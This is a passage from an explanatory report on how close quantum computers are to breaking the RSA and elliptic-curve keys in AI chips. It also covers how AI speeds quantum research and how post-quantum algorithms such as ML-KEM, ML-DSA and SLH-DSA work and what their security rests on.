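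Google, Quantinuum, the neutral-atom company QuEra and the photonics company PsiQuantum also have ambitious plans for 2028 or 2029. These targets help companies attract money and staff, so they are weak evidence on their own. Proctor and colleagues calculate that reaching scientifically useful machines in the early 2030s, as planned in some roadmaps, would require progress about four times as fast as the trend since 2018.

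### The forecasts

The longest-running expert survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, asked 26 specialists how likely it was that someone would build a machine able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. The respondents chose from broad probability ranges, so the averages depend on whether one reads the answers pessimistically or optimistically.

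Other forecasts rely on individual judgement or a model. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) recalled an estimate he gave in 2023. Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum attacks, built a model from published research. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Aaronson Warns* that the theorist Scott Aaronson has relayed the views of hardware experts he trusts.

| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
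|---|---|---|
| Mosca and Piani, survey of 26 experts | RSA-2048 broken in under 24 hours | 28–49% within 10 years, 51–70% within 15 |
| Bernstein, 2023 | RSA-2048 broken | 50% by 2029 in secret, 50% by 2032 in public |
| Project Eleven, 2026 | CRQC | 2033, with scenarios from 2030 to 2042 |
| Germany's Federal Office for Information Security | CRQC | Within 15 years, possibly 10 |
| Experts cited by Aaronson, 2026 | Code-breaking machine possible | Around 2029 |
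| Proctor and colleagues, trend without error correction | Circuits large enough for useful problems | 2050–2070 |

The last row extends the growth of machines without error correction, which the source paper predicts will level off, so it is not really a forecast. It shows that improving today's machines at the present rate will not break RSA-2048 soon, and that the earlier dates all depend on error correction changing the trend.

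### How much weight the survey can bear

The survey's optimistic ten-year average rose from 34% to 49% in a year, and the pessimistic one from 14% to 28%. Ivezic (2026), in a critique also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, doubts that these jumps mean much. The number of respondents has fallen from 37 in 2023 to 26, and the middle answer option covers 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing their answers can move the average noticeably. None of the respondents works in China. Ivezic runs a quantum-security consultancy and prefers a benchmark of his own, but these objections don't depend on that benchmark.

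The experts also disagree more than the averages suggest, so a planner who uses the average is relying on an estimate few of them would choose. Six put the chance of a CRQC within ten years above 70%, while seven put it at 5% or less.

The survey's 24-hour limit makes its event harder than anything an attacker needs to do to forge an AI chip's attestation reports. Most recent designs for breaking RSA-2048 would take days or months, which is too slow for the survey but fast enough to break a key that stays in a chip for years. Breaking elliptic-curve keys also takes a smaller machine than breaking RSA-2048. And the respondents answered before three papers in early 2026 lowered the estimates for RSA and elliptic curves. So 28–49% is probably too low for the keys in AI chips, if the experts are right about hardware.

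Secret research could also bring the date forward. Most of the 22 experts who answered a question about covert work thought it could change the timeline by two years or more.

### Aaronson's change of mind and the 2029 deadlines

Aaronson has long criticised exaggerated claims about quantum computing, which makes his recent change of view more informative than a company's roadmap. He writes in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that hardware progress in 2025 met or exceeded his expectations. Several kinds of machine had reached two-qubit gates that work more than 99.9% of the time, around the level that error correction needs. He therefore takes the 2028 and 2029 roadmaps more seriously, without predicting that they will succeed. Peter Shor told *New Scientist* in the summer of 2026 that the machines "are still toys, but they'll stop being toys very soon" (Ball, 2026,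 *The quantum algorithm that could crack the world*).

Some large technology firms are working to a similar date. The internet company Cloudflare aims to finish migrating to quantum-resistant algorithms by 2029, according to a participant in a Hacker News discussion started by bwesterb, and Google has reportedly set itself the same year. These deadlines aren't forecasts of when a CRQC will arrive. A company that thought a CRQC had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 could still sensibly aim for 2029, because it would lose much more by finishing late than by finishing early.

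Government warnings also focus more on preparation than on dates. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that failing to prepare could be "catastrophic" for the economy, according to Combs (2026) in *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'*.

### The argument from factoring records

Sceptics can point out that nobody has used Shor's algorithm to factor a number too hard for a schoolchild. In 2025, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the published records in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*, in which a dog barked three times to give 3, a factor of both 15 and 21.

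Gutmann and Neuhaus's serious point is that experimenters had picked numbers that were easy to factor, or had used knowledge of the answer to simplify the circuit. Some of the largest records factored the product of two almost equal primes. A home computer from 1981 can factor such a number, even one with 2,048 bits, by taking its square root and checking nearby values. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose that future tests use random factors that the experimenters don't know.

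Questionable claims have continued since then. A commenter on Schneier's *possible new result in quantum factorization* (2026) explains that a new method depends on a non-quantum computation that grows exponentially, and that the largest number its inventors tested was 1,363.

Gutmann and Neuhaus are right about the records, but the records don't show that a CRQC is far away. Gidney explained in a 2025 blog post why 21 is so much harder to factor than 15. Shor's algorithm multiplies by *a*, *a*², *a*⁴ and so on, keeping only the remainders after division by the number being factored. For 15 with *a* = 7, the multipliers are 7, 4 and then only 1s, so nearly all the multiplications do nothing. For 21 with *a* = 2, they are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, and none can be skipped. By Gidney's count, factoring 21 takes over a hundred times as many two-qubit gates as factoring 15.

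A quantum computer needs good error correction to factor even 21, but with it could factor far larger numbers. The largest number factored should therefore stay small for a long time and then rise quickly. Until it rises, logical error rates and the size of circuits that machines can run are better measures of progress.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a more demanding intermediate test: solving a 512-bit version, with an 80-bit exponent, of the problem behind the original Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Ordinary computers can solve it, but a quantum computer would need every component of the RSA attack, with no shortcuts. On their cat-qubit design, the test would take 6,656 qubits and 21 minutes. The qubits would have to go two months without a bit flip, compared with about a hundred years for RSA-2048.

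Breaking RSA-2048 would take only 3.4 times as many qubits as passing this test, though the qubits would have to be much more stable. Waiting for a convincing factoring record may therefore leave little time to replace the keys in AI chips.

### AI decoders

AI's clearest contribution so far is to decoding, the task of working out from the error checks which qubits have failed. On a superconducting machine, new checks arrive about every microsecond. If the decoder can't keep up, a backlog builds and the calculation waits longer and longer. A less accurate decoder also leaves more errors uncorrected, so the machine needs more qubits.

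Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, published in *Nature* in 2024, is a neural-network decoder trained on simulated and real error data. On data from Google's older Sycamore chip, it made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional method and 30% fewer than a leading fast one, but it was too slow to use during a calculation. AlphaQubit 2, from 2025, decoded surface codes up to distance 11 in less than a microsecond per cycle on commercial AI chips, and was more accurate than leading real-time decoders. Gidney's attack requires decoding more than a hundred active patches at distance 25, each with about five times as many error checks as a distance-11 patch.

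A rough calculation shows how far a more accurate decoder could reduce the number of qubits needed. In the standard approximation for the surface code, the logical error rate is proportional to (*p*/*t*) raised to the power (*d* + 1)/2, where *p* is the physical error rate, *t* the threshold and *d* the distance. If a better decoder raised the threshold from 1% to 1.1%, Gidney's machine, with a physical error rate of 0.1%, would need a distance of 24 instead of 25 and about 8% fewer active qubits. The reduction would be larger for hardware closer to the threshold. At a physical error rate of 0.5%, the same improvement would cut the required distance by about 12% and the number of qubits by over 20%.

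Decoding speed may matter more than accuracy, because a machine with no real-time decoder can't run Shor's algorithm at all. In the September experiment on Helios, Berthusen and colleagues decoded the results after the runs had ended. Rehman (2026) reports in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* that by December, Quantinuum had run a complete set of logical operations while NVIDIA processors decoded the errors. Hardware built for AI is therefore helping to remove a bottleneck, although decoding on GPUs doesn't necessarily involve a neural network. Real-time decoding is easier with ions than with superconducting qubits, because operations on ions are far slower.

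### AI for calibration and error-correcting codes

Qubits drift out of tune, and engineers normally stop the machine to adjust them. An attack that runs for days can't stop every few hours. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of Quantum Error Correction* (2025), Sivak and colleagues at Google trained an AI agent to adjust the controls while the machine runs, using the error checks as feedback. When they deliberately disturbed the settings, the agent kept the logical error rate 3.5 times as stable as it was without the agent. This addresses the obstacle, though a CRQC would have thousands of times as many qubits to keep in tune.

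The search for better codes could save more qubits, because codes account for most of the difference between Gidney's million qubits and the designs with tens of thousands. The codes found in early AI work were small. Olle, Zen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that discovered codes with up to 25 physical qubits and a distance of 5, whereas the largest code in the atom-based design has 5,278 data qubits and a distance of up to 24. Evaluating a code that large takes heavy simulation, so an AI system gets slower feedback than it would on a small code.

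### AI for circuits and proofs

Circuit design suits AI because a computer can count the gates in a proposed circuit and test it on random inputs within seconds. AlphaTensor-Quantum, another Google DeepMind system from 2024, searches for circuits that use fewer of the most resource-intensive gates. It matched the best human designs for some of the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm and found an efficient way to multiply in certain finite fields. Matching existing designs saves researchers time but doesn't reduce the resources the attack needs.

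AI agents also wrote the machine-checked proofs in *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, while humans checked whether the statements matched the published research. The proofs cover older circuits, including the 2017 circuit for 256-bit curves that IonQ and others have since improved on, and they leave out noise and error correction. This work makes existing estimates more trustworthy but doesn't lower them. However, it gives future agents a library of verified parts, and an agent that can check its own circuits can try many more designs.

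Outsiders may not hear about the next improvement in quantum attacks. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of better attacks. But Schrottenloher came close to matching their unpublished circuits within months, so secrecy doesn't keep others from finding an improvement. Capable AI systems should make rediscovery easier.

### Fabrication, cooling and wiring

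Better circuits reduce the size of the machine needed, but someone still has to build it. If AI halved the number of qubits in Google's elliptic-curve attack, the machine would still need about 250,000, 1,600 times as many as IBM Boston has. More qubits also require more cooling, wiring and control electronics, as the company Alice & Bob notes in *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026).

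AI can suggest chip layouts and analyse test results, but engineers still have to make each superconducting chip, cool it close to absolute zero and measure it to know whether a change worked. Atom-based machines need stronger lasers and faster cameras, and cat qubits need far longer times between bit flips than anyone has measured. These improvements have to be tested in a laboratory, where AI can speed up work less than it can in software.

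The balance between the two kinds of progress depends on the design. Alice & Bob's estimate for breaking RSA-2048 fell from about 350,000 qubits in 2023 to 23,000 in 2026. If AI continued that trend, the machine might become small enough that the date would depend mainly on the quality of the qubits rather than the difficulty of building it.

### Do the forecasts allow for faster AI progress?

The published forecasts make little or no explicit allowance for AI speeding up progress. In Ivezic's account of the expert survey, the respondents' reasons for optimism were Google's Willow chip, progress with atoms and ions, and better algorithms, but not AI. Bernstein made his estimate in 2023, before AI systems could do much research, and warned that forecasters often ignore advances in algorithms. Proctor and colleagues extrapolate their trend lines from past hardware progress, so the lines would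 reflect an AI speed-up only after it had begun.

More recent commentary does connect the two subjects. In *Quantum poses the next big cybersecurity threat. Urgent preparation is needed*, Wade (2026) links recent advances to concern about widely used cryptography and describes AI as already exposing weaknesses in digital infrastructure.

How much AI could bring the date forward depends on how fast hardware is improving. Suppose AI found a way to make the circuit for the RSA attack ten times smaller. The size of circuit that Quantinuum's machines can run has doubled about every 1.4 years, and at that pace the discovery would bring the attack forward by nearly five years. If the size doubled about every four months, as the early-2030s roadmaps require, the discovery would bring the attack forward by only 14 months.

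An AI breakthrough in algorithms would therefore matter most in scenarios where a CRQC otherwise looks distant. It would also come with less warning than a hardware breakthrough, because a company needs years to build a larger machine but can run a better circuit on an existing machine as soon as someone finds it.

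## Which algorithms replace RSA and elliptic curves?

The first three replacements became US standards in August 2024. ML-KEM replaces Diffie–Hellman key exchange, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA replace RSA and ECDSA signatures. All three are examples of post-quantum cryptography (PQC), algorithms that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers believe will withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors, and nobody has found a period in this problem for Shor's algorithm to exploit. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

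The new algorithms are fast enough for nearly everything an AI chip does, but their keys and signatures are much longer. An ECDSA signature on the P-384 curve takes 96 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes.

### NIST's competition

In 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to submit algorithms for public scrutiny. It received 82, according to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024). After three rounds of analysis it chose four in 2022, and it added a fifth, HQC, in March 2025. Each has a number in the series of Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS):

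- FIPS 203: ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, for key exchange
- FIPS 204: ML-DSA, formerly Dilithium, for signatures in general
- FIPS 205: SLH-DSA, formerly SPHINCS+, for signatures based on hash functions
- FIPS 206: FN-DSA, formerly Falcon, for shorter signatures (not yet published)
- FIPS 207: HQC, a backup for ML-KEM (not yet published)

FIPS 206 (FN-DSA) and FIPS 207 (HQC) are both late. Perlner told a NIST conference in September 2025 that the FN-DSA draft was basically written and awaiting approval (*FIPS 206 Status Update*). NIST planned to publish a draft for HQC about a year after choosing it and a final standard by 2027, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Adds HQC as Fifth Algorithm for Post Quantum Encryption*. The news list on NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page, last updated on 27 October 2026, shows neither draft. A company designing a chip now can't be confident that the details of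 either standard will stay the same.

NIST is also looking for more signature schemes, partly in case someone finds a weakness in the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA and FN-DSA. Nine candidates entered the third round in May 2026. Only one, HAWK, is lattice-based (*NIST Narrows the Field*, 2026). The round should last about two years (The Quantum Insider, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round*, 2026), so any resulting standard will come too late for chips now in design.

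### Learning with errors by hand

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on a problem called learning with errors, which the computer scientist Oded Regev introduced in 2005. A small version shows how the problem can hide one bit of data.

The receiver's private key is a pair of numbers, *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. All arithmetic wraps around at 17, so 18 counts as 1. The receiver chooses four random combinations of *x* and *y*, works out each one, and makes every answer either 1 too high or 1 too low. The results are the public key:

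- 2*x* + 7*y* ≈ 8 (the true value is 7)
- 5*x* + 4*y* ≈ 0 (the true value is 1)
- 8*x* + 3*y* ≈ 6 (the true value is 5)
- 6*x* + 11*y* ≈ 4 (the true value is 5)

If the answers were exact, the first two equations would be enough to find *x* and *y*. An attacker who treats those two as exact gets *x* = 7 and *y* = 4, which misses the third answer by 6. The usual way of solving equations multiplies them by constants and subtracts one from another, which multiplies the errors too. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors soon grow large enough to hide the solution.

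Anyone can now send the receiver an encrypted bit.

1. The sender adds up a random selection of the equations. The first three give 15*x* + 14*y* ≈ 14.
2. To send a 0, the sender leaves the answer at 14. To send a 1, they add 8, which is about half of 17. That makes 22, which wraps around to 5. The ciphertext is the two coefficients, 15 and 14, and the answer.
3. The receiver works out 15 × 3 + 14 × 5 = 115, which wraps around to 13, and subtracts it from the answer. For a 0 this leaves 14 − 13 = 1, which is close to 0. For a 1 it leaves 5 − 13 = −8, which wraps around to 9 and is close to half of 17.

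The errors in any selection add up to at most 2 in either direction, so the receiver never mistakes one bit for the other.

An attacker could break this example by trying all 289 possible pairs, since only 3 and 5 fit all four equations. The strongest version of ML-KEM has 1,024 unknowns and wraps around at 3,329. Cryptographers call such schemes lattice-based because the noisy answers describe a point near a regular grid, or lattice, in hundreds of dimensions, and finding the secret amounts to finding the closest grid point.

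### How ML-KEM agrees on a key

ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, in which one side chooses a random value and sends it to the other in encrypted form. To save space, it groups numbers into polynomials with 256 coefficients, so that one ciphertext carries 256 bits. It also generates the random coefficients of the equations from a short seed, which the public key contains in their place. Between a driver and a GPU, the exchange could work like this:

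1. The driver creates a key pair and sends the GPU the public key.
2. The GPU picks 32 random bytes, encrypts them under that key and sends back the ciphertext.
3. The driver decrypts the bytes. Both sides hash them together with a fingerprint of the public key to get the same 256-bit secret, from which they derive their AES keys.

The errors could flip a bit and leave the two sides with different secrets. NIST puts the probability at 2⁻¹⁷⁴·⁸ for ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, so this will never happen in practice.

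The simple encryption above has a more serious weakness. An attacker could send the receiver slightly altered ciphertexts and watch for the point where a 0 turns into a 1. This would reveal the size of the errors and eventually the private key. To prevent this, the sender in ML-KEM derives all the random choices in the encryption from the 32 bytes. After decrypting, the receiver repeats the encryption and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. If they differ, the receiver uses an unrelated random-looking key, so the attacker learns nothing useful.

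ML-KEM can also protect the AES key that encrypts stored model weights. The key service encapsulates a secret with the recipient's ML-KEM public key, then uses that secret to encrypt the weights' key with AES.

### How ML-DSA signs

An ML-DSA private key is again a list of small numbers, *s*. The public key gives random coefficients *A* and the noisy answers *t* ≈ *As*. The owner signs by showing that they know *s* without revealing it.

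1. The signer picks a fresh list of random masking numbers, *y*, and computes *w* = *Ay*.
2. The signer rounds *w* and hashes it together with the message. The hash determines a challenge, *c*.
3. The signer computes the response *z* = *y* + *cs*. The signature consists mainly of *z* and the hash.

The checker computes *Az* − *ct*. The parts containing *s* nearly cancel, which leaves roughly *Ay*. Rounding removes most of the remaining difference, and a short hint in the signature corrects the rest. The checker then hashes the result with the message and compares that hash with the one in the signature. They also check that the numbers in *z* are small, because a forger could easily find large ones that satisfy the equations.

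Publishing every response can leak the private key. Suppose the masking number lies between −100 and 100, and the secret part *cs* lies between −2 and 2. A response of 102 would show that *cs* is 2. The signer therefore discards any response outside −98 to 98 and starts again with a new masking number. Within that range, every response is equally likely whatever the value of *cs*.

A single number rarely fails this test, but a signature with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, requires all 1,792 numbers in the response and another 2,048 in a related check to pass. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) gives an expected average of 3.85 attempts per signature. At that rate, about one signature in 20 takes more than ten attempts.

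A signer must also never use the same mask for two different messages, because subtracting one response from the other would remove the mask and expose *s*. By default, ML-DSA derives the mask from fresh random data, the message and a secret stored in the private key, so even a chip with a faulty random number generator is unlikely to repeat a mask.

In FN-DSA, the signer instead hashes the message to a point in space and uses the private key to find a lattice point close to it. This gives shorter signatures, but signing normally uses floating-point arithmetic, in which small rounding errors can be dangerous. Mattsson (2025), in *FIPS 206 Status Update*, called it worrisome to run FN-DSA on a floating-point unit outside a certified cryptographic module. In the same discussion, Perlner said NIST would consider a fixed-point version after public comment on the first draft.

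### Signing with nothing but hashes

D'Onghia and Lioy prefer hash-based signatures for secure boot because researchers have studied hash functions for longer than lattice problems. These signatures are built from keys that can each safely sign only one message.

Suppose the message is a single number from 0 to 15. The signer picks a random secret and hashes it 15 times in a row, and the final value is the public key. To sign the number 9, the signer publishes the result of hashing the secret 9 times. The verifier hashes that value 6 more times and checks that the result matches the public key.

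Anyone could turn the signature for 9 into one for 10 by hashing the published value once more. The signer therefore also signs 15 − 9 = 6, using a second chain with its own secret. A forger who raised the first number to 10 would have to lower the second to 5, which would require running the hash function backwards.

In practice, the signer signs a 256-bit hash of the message, split into 64 numbers from 0 to 15, using one chain for each number. Three more chains sign a checksum that falls whenever one of the 64 numbers rises. Each of the 67 chains adds 32 bytes, so the signature takes 2,144 bytes.

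Signing twice with the same key removes this protection. If the signer in the small example signs 9 and later 4, the forger has the first chain from step 4 onwards and the second from step 6 onwards. They can then sign 5, 6, 7 and 8. In the full scheme, two signatures can reveal enough for a forger to use an ordinary computer to search for a malicious file whose signature they can forge.

A Merkle tree combines many one-time keys under one public key. With eight keys, the signer hashes each one-time public key, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one. This last value, the root, is the long-term public key. Each signature contains a one-time signature and three neighbouring hashes, which let the checker compute the root from the one-time public key. With 1,024 keys, each signature needs ten neighbouring hashes.

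### LMS, XMSS and the danger of reuse

LMS and XMSS are two standard schemes of this kind. Their signers must keep a reliable record of which one-time keys they have used. Restoring a signing server from an old backup, or running two copies of it at once, could lead to a key being reused.

For firmware, the manufacturer keeps this record. As D'Onghia and Lioy point out, the chip only checks signatures, so it doesn't need to keep a record. An attestation key is harder to manage because the chip itself signs. If an H100 derived an LMS key from its fused secret at every start, as it does its present attestation key, it would begin again with the first one-time key each time. To prevent this, it would need a counter that kept its value without power and that an attacker couldn't turn back.

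SLH-DSA doesn't need a record of used keys because it has at least 2⁶³ keys. It picks one by hashing the message with a random value, so two signatures will almost never use the same key. A repeat does little harm, because the keys at the bottom of the structure can each safely sign a few messages. Each of these keys contains thousands of secret values or more, and a signature reveals only a small fraction of them.

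A Merkle tree with 2⁶³ keys would be too large to build, so SLH-DSA stacks smaller trees in layers. One-time keys in each layer sign the roots of the trees below, and the signer generates only the trees needed for the current signature. The signer reuses the upper keys, but each always signs the same root, so reuse reveals nothing new. This design makes signatures large, at 7,856 to 49,856 bytes. In April 2026, NIST published a draft of additional SLH-DSA versions that shorten signatures by limiting how many each key can make.

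### Sizes and speeds

The table compares these algorithms with RSA, ECDSA and X25519, a widely used elliptic-curve key exchange. The speeds are rough ratings, partly from Project Eleven. For key exchange, the fourth column gives the size of the reply.

| Algorithm | Use | Public key (bytes) | Signature or ciphertext (bytes) | Relative speed | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-3072 | Signatures | 384 | 384 | Signing slow, checking fast | Factoring |
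| ECDSA P-384 | Signatures | 97 | 96 | Medium | Elliptic-curve logarithm |
| X25519 | Key exchange | 32 | 32 | Fast | Elliptic-curve logarithm |
| ML-KEM-768 | Key exchange | 1,184 | 1,088 | Fast | Learning with errors |
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key exchange | 1,568 | 1,568 | Fast | Learning with errors |
| HQC, strongest version | Key exchange | About 7,200 | About 14,400 | Slower than ML-KEM | Decoding error-correcting codes |
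| ML-DSA-44 | Signatures | 1,312 | 2,420 | Signing medium, checking fast | Learning with errors and a related lattice problem |
| ML-DSA-87 | Signatures | 2,592 | 4,627 | Signing medium, checking fast | The same |
| FN-DSA-512 | Signatures | 897 | 666 | Key generation slow, signing medium, checking fast | Short vectors in NTRU lattices |
| FN-DSA-1024 | Signatures | 1,793 | 1,280 | The same | The same |
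| SLH-DSA | Signatures | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | Signing very slow, checking medium | Hash functions |
| LMS, 1,024 one-time keys | Signatures | 56 | 1,452 | Key generation slow, checking fast | Hash functions |
| XMSS, 1,024 one-time keys | Signatures | 68 | 2,500 | Key generation slow, checking fast | Hash functions |

The LMS figure is for hash chains of 256 steps instead of 16. Using longer chains reduces the number of chains per signature from 67 to 34 but requires more hashing.

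### Which costs matter on a chip

Replacing the key exchange between a CPU and a GPU would add almost no overhead. With ML-KEM-1024, the two sides would exchange about 3 kilobytes instead of about 200 bytes, once per session, before sending perhaps hundreds of gigabytes of weights. AES would still encrypt the weights, so the model would run at the same speed.

Longer keys don't need more fuses, because the chip can store a 48-byte hash of the manufacturer's public key instead of the key itself. For the chip's own identity, NIST allows a device to store only the 32-byte seed from which ML-DSA generates the private key.

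In H100 attestation, the five certificates and the signed report contain about 1 kilobyte of elliptic-curve keys and signatures. The ML-DSA-87 equivalents would take up about 41 kilobytes. A network can carry that easily, but a small security processor with fixed buffers might not have room for the part it handles.

Working memory is also a constraint. The seed in an ML-DSA-87 public key expands to 56 polynomials, which take up about 57 kilobytes at 4 bytes per coefficient. A chip can save memory by generating them piece by piece, but this takes more time.

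D'Onghia and Lioy warn that ML-DSA is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which work out a private key from measurements such as a chip's power use. A chip would need protection against these attacks wherever it holds a private key, as it does for attestation. Checking firmware uses only a public key, so there is no secret to leak.

ML-DSA takes a varying number of attempts to produce a signature. This could disrupt location checks, where one extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A better design would have the chip reply quickly using a random secret it had already committed to, then sign a record of the exchange.

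Larger signatures would be the greatest burden for Petrie's embedded off-switch, which has 10,000 security blocks. If each block needed its own ML-DSA-44 signature, a licence for one chip would grow from 640 kilobytes to 24 megabytes. The authoriser could avoid this by arranging the chip's nonces in a Merkle tree and signing only the root. Each block would then need the shared signature and 14 hashes.

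Every block would still need a circuit to check that signature. Even for FN-DSA-512, storing one polynomial in ordinary on-chip memory takes about 43,000 transistors, slightly more than Petrie's estimate for a whole ECDSA block. LMS would suit the blocks better, because a hash circuit can check its chains one at a time with very little memory. But 100,000 chips with daily licences would use 36.5 million one-time keys a year, and the largest single LMS tree holds 33.5 million. The authoriser would have to stack trees, as SLH-DSA does, or issue licences less often.

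## How sure are we that the lattice schemes are hard to break?

No known attack comes close to breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA at the sizes NIST standardised, even with a quantum computer. But nobody has proved that the lattice problems behind them are hard, and in 2026 AI systems helped find several new attacks on problems of this type. If one of these attacks became practical, operators could replace ML-KEM wherever it runs in software, but they couldn't replace an algorithm in a chip's read-only boot code, so that algorithm needs a safer foundation.

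### Why cryptographers trust lattices

In 2005, Regev proved that anyone who could solve randomly chosen learning-with-errors problems could also find fairly short vectors in every lattice, with the help of a quantum computer (Fernandez, 2026, *Beyond LWE*). Random keys are therefore not an easy special case. Similar proofs cover the structured lattices in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. However, the proofs don't show that short vectors are hard to find in even the hardest lattices, and they are too loose to use for choosing key lengths.

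Designers instead choose key sizes according to the best known attack, lattice reduction, which works roughly like this:

1. The attacker turns the public key into a lattice in which the secret numbers and errors form an unusually short vector.
2. Searching all the dimensions together would take too long, so the attacker looks for the shortest vector in one block of dimensions at a time and uses the results to simplify the description of the whole lattice.
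3. Within each block, the attacker "sieves". They collect an enormous list of vectors, subtract pairs that point in similar directions, keep the differences that are shorter, and repeat.

Fernandez cites estimates that sieving in *d* dimensions takes about 2^(0.292*d*) steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.257*d*) on a quantum computer. Breaking ML-KEM-1024 requires sieving in blocks of about 877 dimensions, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ steps on an ordinary computer and 2²²⁵ on a quantum computer. An older quantum method would have needed 2²³². A quantum computer therefore helps much less against ML-KEM-1024 than it does against RSA.

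The table gives the estimated work on an ordinary computer in logic gates. NIST's benchmark comes from AES, or from SHA-256 for ML-DSA-44.

| Algorithm | NIST's benchmark | Designers' estimate | After a 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹⁵² | 2¹⁴⁰ |
| ML-KEM-768 | 2²⁰⁷ | 2²¹⁵ | 2¹⁹⁵ |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 2²⁷² | 2²⁸⁷ | 2²⁶⁰ |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2¹⁴⁶ | 2¹⁵⁹ | – |
| ML-DSA-65 | 2²⁰⁷ | 2²¹⁷ | – |
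| ML-DSA-87 | 2²⁷² | 2²⁸⁵ | – |

ML-KEM's designers warned that their figures could be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands in either direction. The last column comes from Kévin Carrier and colleagues, who improved a method called the dual attack. An Israeli group, MATZOV, had claimed a similar improvement in 2022, but other cryptographers showed that its analysis relied on faulty assumptions. Carrier and colleagues avoided those assumptions and estimated that all three versions of ML-KEM fall below NIST's benchmarks, by a factor of about 11 for the smallest and 5,000 for the largest.

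This shortfall has no practical effect today. The Bitcoin network, at the rate it computes hashes, would need about 100 million years to perform 2¹⁴⁰ gate operations. The estimates also assume that memory adds no difficulty, although the designers' version of the attack on ML-KEM-512 needs over 10²⁷ bytes. Gradual improvements of this kind are unlikely to break the standards, but a new idea might.

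### Failures and false alarms

In 2022, researchers used new ideas to break two other post-quantum candidates on ordinary computers. In February, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a key for the signature scheme Rainbow in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. In July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the key-exchange scheme SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Neither scheme uses lattices, but Rainbow was 17 years old and the method behind SIKE was 11, so surviving years of study is only moderate evidence that a scheme is secure.

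In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, dated 10 April 2024, Chen claimed that a quantum algorithm could solve some versions of learning with errors, a lattice problem, in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Eight days later Chen reported an error in the ninth step, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently, and withdrew the claim. Fernandez calculates that even a correct version would not have worked at the parameters of any deployed scheme, because it needed many equations with very small errors. A 2025 attempt to repair the algorithm depends on extra information that an attacker may not have.

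On 6 August 2026, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm inspired Shor's, announced a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to learning with errors. Nine days later, three researchers proved that the algorithm can't work because it discards information it needs later, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Simon has not withdrawn the claim, but Fernandez finds that Simon's latest reply doesn't fix this flaw. Fernandez also points out that refuting one algorithm doesn't show that the problem is hard.

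Classic McEliece, the main alternative to lattices for key exchange, has problems too. It dates from 1978 and relies on error-correcting codes. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found ways to exploit the structure of those codes on ordinary computers. The lowest estimates for the main step of the attack range from 2⁸⁹ to 2¹²⁸ operations. These estimates depend on assumptions that researchers have tested only on small keys. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security now advises against new deployments of Classic McEliece. HQC, NIST's backup for ML-KEM, uses a different type of code.

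### Attacks found with AI

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK, a lattice-based signature candidate that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reports that the model took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Against a small test version, HAWK-256, the attack recovered a full key in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK's designers have since withdrawn it. The attack doesn't carry over to ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

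The same model sped up an existing attack on a weakened version of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds and still requires the attacker to choose an impractical number of messages, so it doesn't threaten the full cipher.

*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, October 2026) describes attacks on scaled-up versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, developed with help from OpenAI's models. For *n* unknowns, the exponent of the running time on an ordinary computer is about *n*/(2 ln ln *n*), so it grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The value of ln ln *n* is 1.8 when *n* is 512 and reaches 3 only when *n* is about 530 million. Gao and colleagues don't claim any loss of security at current key sizes.

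Other recent attacks on structured lattices build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the refutation is just an exhaustive search when the input has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The algorithm therefore gives an attacker no advantage against a real key.

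### The November 2026 attack on structured lattices

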